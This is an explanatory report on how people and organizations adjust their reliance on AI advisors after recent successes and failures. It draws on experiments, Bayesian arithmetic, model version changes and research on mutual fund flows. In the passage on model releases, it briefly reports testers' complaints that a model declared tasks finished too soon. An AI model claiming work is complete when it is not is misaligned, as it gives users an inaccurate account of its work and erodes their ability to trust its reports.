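# How users and organizations calibrate reliance on AI advisors from recent track records

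## What it means to rely on an AI advisor and to calibrate that reliance

An AI advisor is an AI system whose recommendation a person or organization may follow, adjust or ignore. The advice might be a sales forecast or a chatbot's answer to a question about a rash. The recipient still makes the decision, and so must judge how much weight to give the advice. Few users can inspect how the system works, but they can often see its track record, meaning how its past recommendations turned out, either in their own experience or in published figures.

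Suppose a bakery manager uses an AI forecast to decide how many loaves to bake. For two months the forecasts are closer to actual sales than the manager's own guesses. Then one Saturday the forecast is 300 loaves, customers buy 180, and on Monday the manager goes back to guessing. One Saturday is not enough to tell whether the forecasts are still better on average. If they are, the bakery will now waste more bread or run out more often. But if the miss was the first sign of a real change, such as a software update that made the forecasts worse, dropping them is sensible.

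This report examines whether people and organizations change their reliance on an AI advisor too much in response to recent results, and how this harms them if they do. Investment researchers call this habit performance chasing, which means moving towards a fund (or, here, an advisor) after good recent results and away from it after bad ones, by more than those results justify. A user who leaves because the evidence against an advisor has become strong is not performance chasing, so a user's departure is not enough to diagnose the habit.

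Experiments suggest that the bakery manager is not unusual. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between their own forecast and an algorithm's. Participants who saw the algorithm err lost more trust than participants who saw a human make the same mistake, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024). Researchers call this pattern algorithm aversion. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people took part in a simulated course-planning session with a human advisor, who had AI support in some conditions. Everyone received a valid schedule, but participants whose advisor had at first missed an invalid course trusted the advisor less and said they were less likely to come back. These results apply only loosely to AI advisors because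 they concern a human advisor and stated intentions. People can also make the opposite mistake, called automation complacency, and check a system less because it has worked so far.

### Reliance and stated trust

Reliance means acting on advice, while trust is an attitude towards its source. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has relied on the AI, regardless of how much trust they would report in a questionnaire. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats overreliance as something a person does.

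The distinction has practical consequences, because surveys of trust and figures on use can point in different directions. In a 2025 survey of software developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), yet 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools and only 33% trusted it. The general public looks similar. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports polls in which 29% of Americans used AI tools at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in 2024, while 69% had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best for users. (Trust in a company is not quite trust in its chatbot's answers, so that second pair of numbers is a weaker contrast than it looks.)

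People may rely on a source they do not much trust because it saves time or because the alternative is awkward to reach. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI answers as shallow and prone to fabrication but relied on them heavily. They relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more, partly because of social barriers to asking. Preferences can also differ from behavior. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who discussed a charitable donation with an AI, with a human or with nobody. Final donations did not differ between the groups, despite the preference for AI advice in the title.

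Trust is still relevant, but a trust score is a poor measure of reliance and a worse measure of good judgment. Love and colleagues cite some work that found a strong relationship between reported trust and behavior, and other work that found large gaps between the two. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, argues that neither a high score nor a low one establishes good judgment. Assessing judgment requires knowing whether the user's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance, and whether the user's actions fit the risk of the task.

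### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments on advice use a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Experimenters measure the effect of the advice by comparing the two answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version with AI. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and decided again.

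For questions with a few fixed answers, researchers often count switches, the times people change their first answer after seeing the advice. This is more informative than counting how often the final answer agrees with the AI, because a person who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the AI. Another simple measure is delegation, in which participants choose whose answer will count, as in the forecasting experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Delegation resembles the real decision to adopt or drop an advisor, but the choice is all or nothing, so a slight loss of confidence and a complete one can look the same.

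For numerical questions there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the bakery manager first guesses 200 loaves, the forecast is 300, and the manager bakes 240. The manager moved 40 loaves toward the forecast out of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they followed it completely.

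*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So an advisor's reputation affects reliance even when people have no experience of the advisor. The true average weight may be somewhat lower than 0.39, because the pooled studies showed signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

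Different patterns of reliance can produce the same average weight. Someone who ignores the advice in 70% of cases and adopts it completely in the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, and so does someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time. Love and colleagues point to earlier work in which individual weights bunched at 0, 0.5 and 1, a sign that people mix these strategies. In their own experiment, in which 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors with a machine's help, steady averaging was the most common behavior. This distinction matters for performance chasing because a fall in the average weight after an error could mean that everyone relies on the advice a little less, or that a few people have stopped using it.

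The choice of formula also affects measured reliance. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with advice from a single source. Their weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, but a statistical model that estimated one pooled weight put the personal AI at 0.55. One difficulty is that the ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer, because a tiny shift then counts as a huge one, and the experimenters left out such cases. Researchers also commonly score people who move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. Reliance figures from different times are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

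All these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a long conversation has no single moment of decision, and that a user may accept one part of an answer and discard the rest. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that most scored each interaction separately. Few looked at how reliance develops over time, which is a larger gap for this report's question. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, who may have little accuracy of their own to compare with the machine's.

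### When reliance is calibrated

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be better than the available alternative, and not otherwise. Over-reliance is following advice that is worse than the alternative, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is better. The alternative may be the user's own judgment, a colleague or another AI. An AI that answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly is a good advisor for someone who would get 70% right alone, but a bad one for a specialist who would get 90%. A high score on one kind of task is also weak evidence of how well the AI will do on another.

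Heavy use alone therefore doesn't show that reliance is well calibrated. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, likewise argues that accepting AI advice and delegating to AI have to be judged against evidence of how trustworthy the system is. It adds that people who refuse AI advice are not always misjudging its accuracy, since some object on principle to involving a machine.

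Many researchers have defined appropriate reliance more simply, as following the AI when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the user goes with the AI when the two disagree. The right level is that of a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information.

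An invented example shows the problem with the simpler definition. Suppose an AI alone would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a user alone 70. They disagree on 30, of which the AI gets 20 right and the user 10. A user who can't tell which are which does best by taking the AI's answer on all 30, for a total of 80. That means accepting 10 wrong answers, all of which the simpler definition counts as over-reliance, although following the AI any less would have lowered the expected score. Guo and colleagues find the same tension in published work: people who score below the AI alone seem to have followed it too little, yet the analysis attributes their losses to accepting its mistakes.

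Suppose another user follows the AI in only 20 of the 30 disagreements. If those are the 20 in which the AI is right, the user scores 90. If the user picks the 20 at random, the score averages a little under 77, which is worse than always following the AI. The user relies on the AI equally often in both cases. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by relying in the wrong cases. They measure both in terms of payoff, because it hardly matters whom the user follows when the user and the AI are about equally good.

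A track record mainly helps people decide how much to rely on an AI advisor. A manager who learns that an AI's forecasts beat human guesses four times out of five knows to rely on them in general, but not which ones to doubt. It may also be easier to change how often people follow advice than to improve their judgment of when to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, different ways of presenting the advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct from flawed advice.

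For numerical estimates, the comparison with the alternative yields a best weight. If the errors of user and advisor are independent and neither leans high or low, the weight on the advice that minimizes the expected squared error is

best weight = user's error variance / (user's error variance + advisor's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared error. When the two are equally accurate the best weight is 0.5, the benchmark that Bailey and colleagues use when they conclude that people generally take too little advice. If the advisor's typical error is half the user's, the best weight rises to 0.8. A user who gave such an advisor the average weight of 0.39 would end up with a typical error 64% as large as without advice. At the best weight it would be 45%, and simply copying the advisor would give 50%. These gains shrink if user and advisor tend to make the same mistakes.

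The definition of calibrated reliance includes the word "likely" because even a good advisor is sometimes wrong. An advisor that is right 80% of the time is wrong on one question in five, and a user who followed it on that question did nothing wrong. The bakery manager may have made the error of judging the decision by its result.

### Why fund investors are a useful comparison

People who put money in investment funds face much the same problem. They hand a decision to someone whose skill they cannot observe directly, they see a record of recent results, and they can leave. Those results depend heavily on luck, so a good year may say little about the next one. Funds publish their returns and sizes, and researchers have used decades of this data to estimate how much money investors add after good results and withdraw after bad ones. Researchers can also compare a fund's return with the return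 on the average dollar invested in it, which shows how much investors lose by moving money at the wrong time. No data on that scale exists for AI advisors.

The comparison has limits. An investor always finds out what the fund returned, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn whether the answer was right. A fund investor usually has no forecasting record of their own to compare with the manager's, and the natural alternative to the manager is another fund, often a cheap one that tracks the whole market. A company can also replace the model behind an AI advisor overnight without changing the advisor's name, so last month's record may belong to a different system.

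## How much a short track record can show

Nobody can say that a user reacted too much to recent results without a standard for how much reaction those results justify. Bayesian statistics supplies one. It treats a belief as a starting estimate (a prior) that each new piece of evidence moves by a definite amount. For advice that turns out either right or wrong, the usual rule is Beta-Bernoulli updating:

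new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the user's starting estimate of how often the advisor is right, c is the number of successes since then, and f is the number of failures. S, the strength of the prior, is the number of past cases the starting estimate is worth. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this rule as a benchmark for how people should revise their opinion of an AI.

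Suppose a user starts with p = 0.7 and S = 10, as if they had already seen the advisor get seven cases out of ten right. Five successes in a row raise the estimate to 12/15, or 0.80. A single failure would instead lower it to 7/11, or about 0.64.

A single success would raise the estimate only to 0.73, so a failure moves it more than twice as far. This is because someone who expects the advisor to be right learns little from seeing it succeed. At a starting estimate of 0.9, a failure justifies a drop nine times as large as the rise that a success justifies. People who react more strongly to errors than to successes may therefore be updating correctly rather than showing a bias.

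The order of the results does not affect the formula's estimate. Five successes and one failure give 0.75 whether the failure came first or last. A performance chaser would arrive at a lower estimate if the failure came last. Giving recent results extra weight makes sense only if the advisor, or the work it does, may have changed.

### Weak and strong priors

The same results should move some users much further than others. This table starts every user at 0.70 and varies only the strength of the prior:

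| Prior strength (S) | Estimate after one failure | Estimate after five successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Researchers can measure a person's prior strength with two questions. In an experiment with 240 people, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the formula the two answers differ by 1/(S + 1), so someone who says 0.73 and 0.64 has a prior strength of about 10. Not everyone gave coherent answers. When they reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues had to assume a strength of 10 for 216 of 720 blocks of trials, and they repeated the analysis with 5 and 20 as a check. (Participants moved about half as far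 as the formula prescribes.)

This method tests whether people are consistent with their own priors, but not whether those priors were sensible. A user with S = 2 whose estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.47 after one error passes the test, even if there was good reason to be more confident in the starting estimate.

A sensible strength depends on how much comparable advisors differ in quality. If their true accuracies follow the distribution behind the formula, then

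standard deviation of accuracy = √(p(1 − p) / (S + 1))

If advisors average 70% accuracy, a prior with a strength of 2 implies that they typically differ from that average by about 26 percentage points. The typical difference is about 14 points at a strength of 10 and about 6 points at a strength of 50. A weak prior is therefore reasonable in a market where some products are excellent and others nearly useless. Where the products are much alike, a user should need a lot of evidence before deciding that one of them is special.

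### Telling two advisors apart

Suppose one advisor is right 90% of the time and another 80%. That is a large difference in practice, since the second makes twice as many mistakes. A standard approximation gives the number of cases each advisor must handle before a statistical test is likely to detect a difference between accuracies a and b:

cases per advisor ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

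The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and 80% chance of finding a real difference (the power). Separating 90% from 80% takes about 200 cases each. Separating 90% from 70% takes about 60, and separating 85% from 80% takes about 900. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

Comparing two advisors can take fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because luck in the choice of questions then affects both equally. In the best case, the better advisor fails only on questions that the other also gets wrong, and roughly 80 shared questions are enough. If their errors are unrelated, about 200 are still needed.

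These are standards for researchers, and a user who has to pick one advisor can act on less evidence. After ten cases each, the 90% advisor is ahead of the 80% one about 62% of the time, level with it 21% of the time and behind it 16% of the time, so picking whichever advisor is ahead is better than picking at random. But someone who switched every time the lead changed would often be moving to the worse advisor, and each switch may bring its own burdens, such as learning a new tool.

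Short runs are just as misleading when there is only one advisor. An advisor that is right 80% of the time has a 47% chance of making three errors in a row in 100 cases, so a user who has decided to leave after three straight errors will quite likely leave even if the advisor has not gotten worse. Clean records also prove less than they seem to. An advisor that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 cases without a mistake, which is a reason to keep checking after a good month.

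### Picking the best of many

The more advisors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will have an impressive record by chance. If 20 advisors are each right 60% of the time and each make ten calls, any one of them has only a 4.6% chance of getting nine or more right. But the chance that at least one of the 20 will is 1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁰, or about 61%. With 100 advisors it is 99%. The advisor with the best record is no better than the rest, and should get about six of its next ten calls right.

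Users run into this problem when they try several chatbots and keep the one that did best in the first week, or when a vendor advertises its most successful customer. The record may be accurate, but it means little unless users know how many others it was chosen from.

The fall from nine to six is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow extreme ones. An extreme result usually combines skill and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. If the 20 advisors really differ in skill, the star is probably better than average but not as good as its record. A user with a prior of 0.6 and a strength of 10 would estimate its accuracy at (6 + 9)/20, or 0.75, halfway between the group's average and the star's 90%. The record gets a weight of n/(S + n), where n is the number of cases and S is the strength of the prior. With a strength of 10, that weight is one half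 after ten cases and nine tenths after 90. A user whose prior matches the real spread of skill in the group doesn't need to correct further for having picked the advisor with the best record.

Regression to the mean also makes switching advisors look wiser than it is. Suppose an advisor that is right 80% of the time gets only five of ten calls right, and the user replaces it with another that is also right 80% of the time. The new advisor gets about eight of the next ten calls right, and the user concludes that the switch worked, although keeping the first advisor would have produced the same improvement.

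### Easier tasks and noisy outcomes

This arithmetic assumes that future cases resemble past ones. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows how badly that assumption can fail with a general-purpose assistant. They scripted one simulated AI to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. A user who started at 0.7 with a strength of 10, and then watched it get nine of ten picture questions right, would correctly move to 0.80. That estimate would be far too high for the grammar questions. The experimenters chose the three figures to be easy to distinguish, but real chatbots are also known to be better at some tasks than others.

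The mix of cases can also shift within a single job. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of easy insurance claims and 65% of hard ones, and the office sends it equal numbers of both. Its record is 80%. If the staff then handle the easy claims themselves, its record drops to 65% even though the AI hasn't changed. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would think the AI had become worse.

Recorded outcomes can also misrepresent the quality of advice. A patient may recover badly after sound medical advice, a careless investment tip can make money, and the person grading the advice sometimes makes a mistake. If the recorded outcome is misleading in one case out of ten for both advisors, an advisor that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 82% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the number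 of cases needed to detect it doubles to about 420 per advisor. If one outcome in five is misleading, about 900 are needed. So in fields where results depend heavily on chance, a user may never see enough cases to tell which of two decent advisors is better.

### When the system changes

Collecting 200 cases takes more than six months at one case a day, and few leading AI models stay the same for that long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*), and its successor 69 days later, on November 9 (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*) and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

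At one case a day, 69 days is enough to tell an advisor that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70%, but not from one that is right 80%. Someone who asks for advice once a week would have about ten cases in that time. Users who access a model through an API can sometimes stay on the old version for longer, which keeps its track record relevant, but they miss any improvements.

Published reviews can go out of date even faster. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The company has an interest in that explanation, but if it is right, those reviews described a version that had been replaced by launch day.

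Updates can do harm even when each version is more accurate than the last, as an early experiment showed. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average, and workers could make money only by learning where it failed (on blue squares, for example).

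Halfway through the 150 boxes, the experimenters raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the new version made no new kinds of error, workers earned more. When it failed on boxes the old version had handled well, workers did worse than those who got no update at all, because what they had learned about Marvin was now partly wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now on elderly patients.

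The game was artificial, and its steep penalty for accepting a wrong answer magnified the harm. Still, later work on language models suggests that improvements often come with new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small models with downloadable weights. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 raised the number of right answers from 999 to 1,245, but 274 of the original 999 (27%) became wrong. Part of that loss is probably regression to the mean, since a model that gets a third of the questions right will have got some of them by luck. On grade-school math problems, which the old version mostly solved, only 4% of the right answers became wrong after the same update.

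An update can even help one user and hurt another who does the same job differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with human grades. On one set of queries, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Smaller updates can do much less harm. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of judgments went from right to wrong under the first set of instructions.

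A track record from an old version of an AI advisor gives some evidence about the new version, but less than its length suggests. After an update, a user can keep the same estimate of the advisor's success rate but treat it as based on fewer cases. Suppose the estimate is 0.85 and rests on the equivalent of 70 cases. One more failure would lower it to 0.84. If the user counts the old record as only ten cases after an update, a failure would lower it to 0.77. How many cases the old record should count for depends on how closely the new version resembles the old one, which users usually have to guess.

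### When a strong response is rational

New users should react strongly to what they see, because they have little other evidence. The person in the table with a prior strength of 2 is right to lower their estimate from 0.70 to 0.47 after one error. But these reactions should shrink as the record grows. If the same person has seen 100 cases from an unchanged system and a single result still moves their estimate that much, they are chasing performance.

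One result can also be strong evidence if the advisor's errors normally vary little. The bakery manager's Saturday forecast was off by 120 loaves. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 60 loaves, a miss at least that large happens about one day in twenty and means little. If the standard deviation is 20 loaves, the miss is six standard deviations, which is too large to plausibly be bad luck. The manager then has reason to look for a cause, such as a street closure that the software could not have had data on or a fault in the software.

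A small change in a user's estimate of an advisor's accuracy may justify a complete change in behavior when the advisor and the alternative are about equally good. A user who would be right 67% of the time alone should follow an advisor they rate at 70% and stop once a failure lowers that estimate to 64%. By the user's own estimates, each choice improves expected accuracy by only 3 percentage points, so little would be lost by choosing wrongly, even though the switch can look like an overreaction to a single error. Harmful performance chasing is more likely to be found among users who abandon advisors that are clearly better than the alternative.

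Finally, a strong response to a few errors is rational when the system has probably changed for the worse. Suppose an advisor has been right 90% of the time, and one update in 20 breaks it so that it is right only half the time. If it makes three errors in a row straight after an update, the chance that it is broken is about 87%, and the user should expect it to be right only 55% of the time from now on. Without an update, the prior chance that something broke it just before the errors might be one in a thousand. The three errors then raise that chance to only 11%, and the advisor's expected accuracy is 86%. A user who is right 70% of the time alone should stop following the advice in the first case and keep following it in the second.

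## How fund investors respond to past returns

A fund can grow because its investments gain value or because investors add money. Researchers separate the two by calculating the fund's net flow:

net flow = (assets now − assets before × (1 + return)) / assets before

If a fund starts the year with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $125 million, the return accounts for $10 million of the growth. Investors must have added $15 million more than they withdrew, so the net flow is 15% of starting assets. A negative net flow means that withdrawals exceeded purchases.

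The flow-performance relationship is how much money enters or leaves a fund for a given past return. To estimate it, researchers usually rank similar funds by return from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and regress the next period's flow on that rank, controlling for fund size, fees and other things that might affect flows.

Sirri and Tufano, in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), estimated how net flows into 690 US stock funds varied with the funds' return rankings from 1971 to 1990, using a separate slope for each fifth of the ranking. In the top fifth, a climb of five percentiles, say from the 85th to the 90th, went with 8.4 percentage points more net flow the following year. Elsewhere the same climb went with at most 1.4 points, and in the bottom fifth rank made practically no difference. Together, these estimates imply that a rise from the bottom to the 80th percentile brought a fund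 about 9 points of extra flow, and a rise from there to the top brought another 34.

Funds that lost all their investors might have dropped out of the data, making withdrawals from poorly performing funds look smaller than they were. Sirri and Tufano checked this with a complete sample for 1987 to 1990, counting each closed fund as if investors had withdrawn all their money, and found the same pattern.

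Investors reacted mostly to the latest year's results. When Sirri and Tufano entered the last three years separately, the slope for top funds was 1.03 for the most recent year, 0.31 for the year before and 0.40 for the year before that. Investors with short memories could produce this pattern, but so could investors who gave every year equal weight, because they would already have moved their money in response to the older results and only the newest would be news to them.

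### Fees, marketing and media attention

Choosing among hundreds of funds takes effort, so investors may simply buy the ones they notice. Sirri and Tufano used high fees as a rough sign of heavy marketing, since fund companies spend much of their fee income on selling. Among top performers, the slope was 2.25 for funds with above-median fees and 1.12 for the rest. High fees can reflect things other than marketing, but for the later years they had data on one kind of marketing fee, and funds that charged more of it also gained more from a top ranking.

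Media attention explained less. The researchers counted more than 33,000 mentions of the funds in 20 newspapers and magazines. Funds with more coverage grew faster in the same year, which could mean that coverage attracted money or that growth attracted coverage. The previous year's coverage had no clear effect. Journalists wrote about very bad funds almost as often as about very good ones, so selective reporting can't explain why investors responded mainly to the winners.

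### Do investors leave losing funds?

Fund companies earn fees on the money they manage. If investors add a lot of money after a very good year but withdraw little after a very bad one, managers have a reason to take bigger risks. Partly for this reason, researchers have argued for decades about whether investors really respond so unevenly.

Spiegel and Zhang (2013) argue in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows* that the unevenness comes from pooling different kinds of funds. In their view, flows rise in a straight line with returns for each kind of fund, but the slopes differ, so the pooled data can show a curve. In an invented example, flows rise steadily from 0% at the bottom of the ranking to 10% at the top for old funds, and from 0% to 50% for young funds. If young funds make up a fifth of the funds at the bottom and in the middle, but three fifths at the top, the average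 flow is 0% at the bottom, 9% in the middle and 34% at the top. The average rises much faster in the top half of the ranking, even though each kind of fund follows a straight line. When Spiegel and Zhang instead measured the change in each fund's share of the whole market, they found a straight line.

Yadav and Covachev, in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, reached a different answer using better data, which covered monthly purchases and redemptions (withdrawals) for US stock funds from 2000 to 2013. In an average month, purchases were 3.28% of a fund's assets and redemptions were 2.81%, so most of the movement canceled out in the net figure. Purchases rose most steeply with performance rank among the best third of funds, and redemptions rose most steeply as rank fell among the worst third. Net flow therefore responded strongly to rank at both ends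 and weakly in the middle, in all 14 years.

Yadav and Covachev also found the pattern when they used market shares, and when they analyzed young, small funds separately from the rest, the remedy Spiegel and Zhang recommend. They argue that net flows and changes in market share must give the same result because one is a linear function of the other. This argument is less convincing than their data, because the conversion depends on each fund's size, so a sample of large and small funds could still give different curves.

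Investors' tendency to respond more strongly to high returns than to low ones may also have weakened. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) reports that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000. Before 2000, funds with poor results took more risk late in the year, but afterwards they did not, which is consistent with a smaller reward for taking risks. Investors also responded less to top funds when funds' returns were close together, which is sensible because the top funds were then only slightly better than the rest. Tay (2008), in *Time-Varying Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that the relationship between flows and performance varied with economic activity, so studies of different periods may reach different results and still be correct.

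Researchers agree that investors put money into funds with good past returns. The claim that investors ignore bad returns has much weaker support, and records of purchases and redemptions are evidence against it, at least for the period since 2000.

### Simple extrapolation

The results may justify investors' response, so none of this yet shows performance chasing. The simplest performance-chasing explanation is that investors expect recent returns to continue without considering how much of those returns came from luck.

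*Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) shows that people respond to past returns even when the differences between funds' returns are almost pure noise. In its three experiments, 1,600 Americans chose between two simulated funds 60 times, once for each month of market data. Both funds earned the return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, plus or minus a random amount. The only lasting difference was the annual fee, which in two of the experiments was 0.1% for one fund and 0.7% for the other. Participants saw both returns after each choice and received a bonus that depended on the funds they had picked.

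Participants were more likely to choose whichever fund had the higher return the month before, and the bigger its lead, the more likely they were to choose it. They still did this after dozens of rounds. The share of choices that went to the cheaper fund rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points over the whole task.

The investors could hardly have learned the value of low fees from the returns, though. The fee gap was 0.05 percentage points a month, and the random part of each fund's return had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the cheaper fund had the higher return in only about 50.7% of months. By the standard used earlier for telling two advisors apart, detecting its advantage from returns alone would take about 2,000 years of monthly results. The fees were on the screen throughout, and most people used them. With no warning about past performance, experienced investors picked the cheaper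 fund 86% of the time and inexperienced ones 66%. Among experienced investors with the highest financial literacy scores, last month's returns had almost no effect on which fund they chose.

Real investors also seem to respond to patterns that have little to do with skill. *Beyond Returns* examines how a fund's price path curves, as when most of a gain comes late in the period. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in this curvature was associated with 0.34% more flow a month, and that the association remained after controlling for the fund's published rating. This is consistent with investors expecting the most recent trend to continue.

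Extrapolation alone doesn't explain why money might stay in bad funds; something must also hold investors back. Sirri and Tufano mention a reluctance to recognize losses. *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns* (Lynch and Musto, 2003) lists other obstacles from earlier research, including taxes on selling, brokers' advice and retirement plans with few alternatives. It also cites an estimate that only 2% to 3% of investors were in the worst eighth of funds, compared with about 28% in the best eighth. So most investors were not staying in the worst funds, even if the money there moved slowly.

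### Rational learning with limited capacity

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that rational investors could also put large sums into last year's best-performing funds. In its model, a fund's costs per dollar rise as it grows, because buying a large amount of an underpriced stock pushes its price up and a manager with too much money runs out of good ideas.

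Nobody in the model knows a manager's skill for certain, so investors learn about it from returns:

new estimate of skill = old estimate + (return above the index, after costs) / (S + t)

In this formula, t is the number of years the fund has existed, including the latest one, and S is the strength of the investors' prior, measured in years. Investors update as in the Beta-Bernoulli formula, but from returns instead of right and wrong answers. They then move money until they expect each fund to do as well as a cheap index fund.

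Suppose each $100 million under management reduces a fund's annual return by one percentage point. Investors think a new manager's skill adds 3 points a year, so they invest $300 million, which brings the fund's expected advantage over the index to zero. In its first year the fund beats the index by 6 points. If S is 5, investors raise their estimate of the manager's skill by 1 point (6/6), to 4. They add money until the fund holds $400 million and the expected advantage is zero again. The same result from a ten-year-old fund would raise the estimate by only 0.4 points (6/15).

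In this model, flows follow past returns even though those returns do not predict future ones. The winning manager was better than investors had thought, and collects the benefit as fees on a larger fund. Investors who arrive after the good year can expect neither to gain nor to lose by it. So a fund may fail to repeat its success even if that success came from skill, and investors can put money into recent winners without being naive. The model also predicts that flows are more sensitive to returns at young funds, and Yadav and Covachev found this for funds that were both young and small.

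The model is weakest at predicting how much money each fund holds. Roussanov, Ruan and Wei (2018), in *Marketing Mutual Funds*, estimated a version of it for US stock funds. Most funds were larger than the model predicted and earned their investors clearly less than the benchmark. The 10% of funds with the highest predicted skill after fees were smaller than the model predicted and could still outperform the benchmark. Investors had therefore moved too little money to the best funds and left too much in the others.

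Roussanov and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of searching for funds, as Sirri and Tufano had done. They estimate that considering one more fund costs the average investor the equivalent of 0.39% of the investment, and that marketing affects a fund's size nearly as much as performance or fees do. Investors can therefore overreact to the records they see while underreacting to better ones they don't come across.

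### When bad results lead to a new strategy

Lynch and Musto offer a rational reason for investors to ignore the difference between bad and very bad returns. Fund companies tend to replace a manager or strategy that has failed and keep one that has succeeded. In Lynch and Musto's model, a return has three uncertain parts: the company's lasting ability, the quality of its current strategy, and luck. If the company keeps the strategy, a good return is evidence about both the ability and the strategy behind future returns. If it drops the strategy, only its general ability carries over, so it matters much less whether the old strategy lost 10% or 20%.

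Earlier research that Lynch and Musto cite found that funds replaced their managers after 10.5% of years in the bottom half of the ranking and 5.3% of years in the top half. In their own tests, Lynch and Musto used two signs of a change in strategy, manager replacements and shifts in the kinds of risk a fund took. Among poor performers, flows of investors' money depended less on how poor the returns had been if the fund had changed strategy. This held in all six versions of the test and was statistically significant in five.

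The explanation also requires that returns become less predictable after a change. Lynch and Musto confirmed this only when they used manager replacements as the measure of change. They acknowledge that the theory also doesn't explain why anyone stays in the very worst funds, whose bad results tend to continue. If Yadav and Covachev are right that withdrawals rise steeply among the worst funds, there is less investor indifference to explain.

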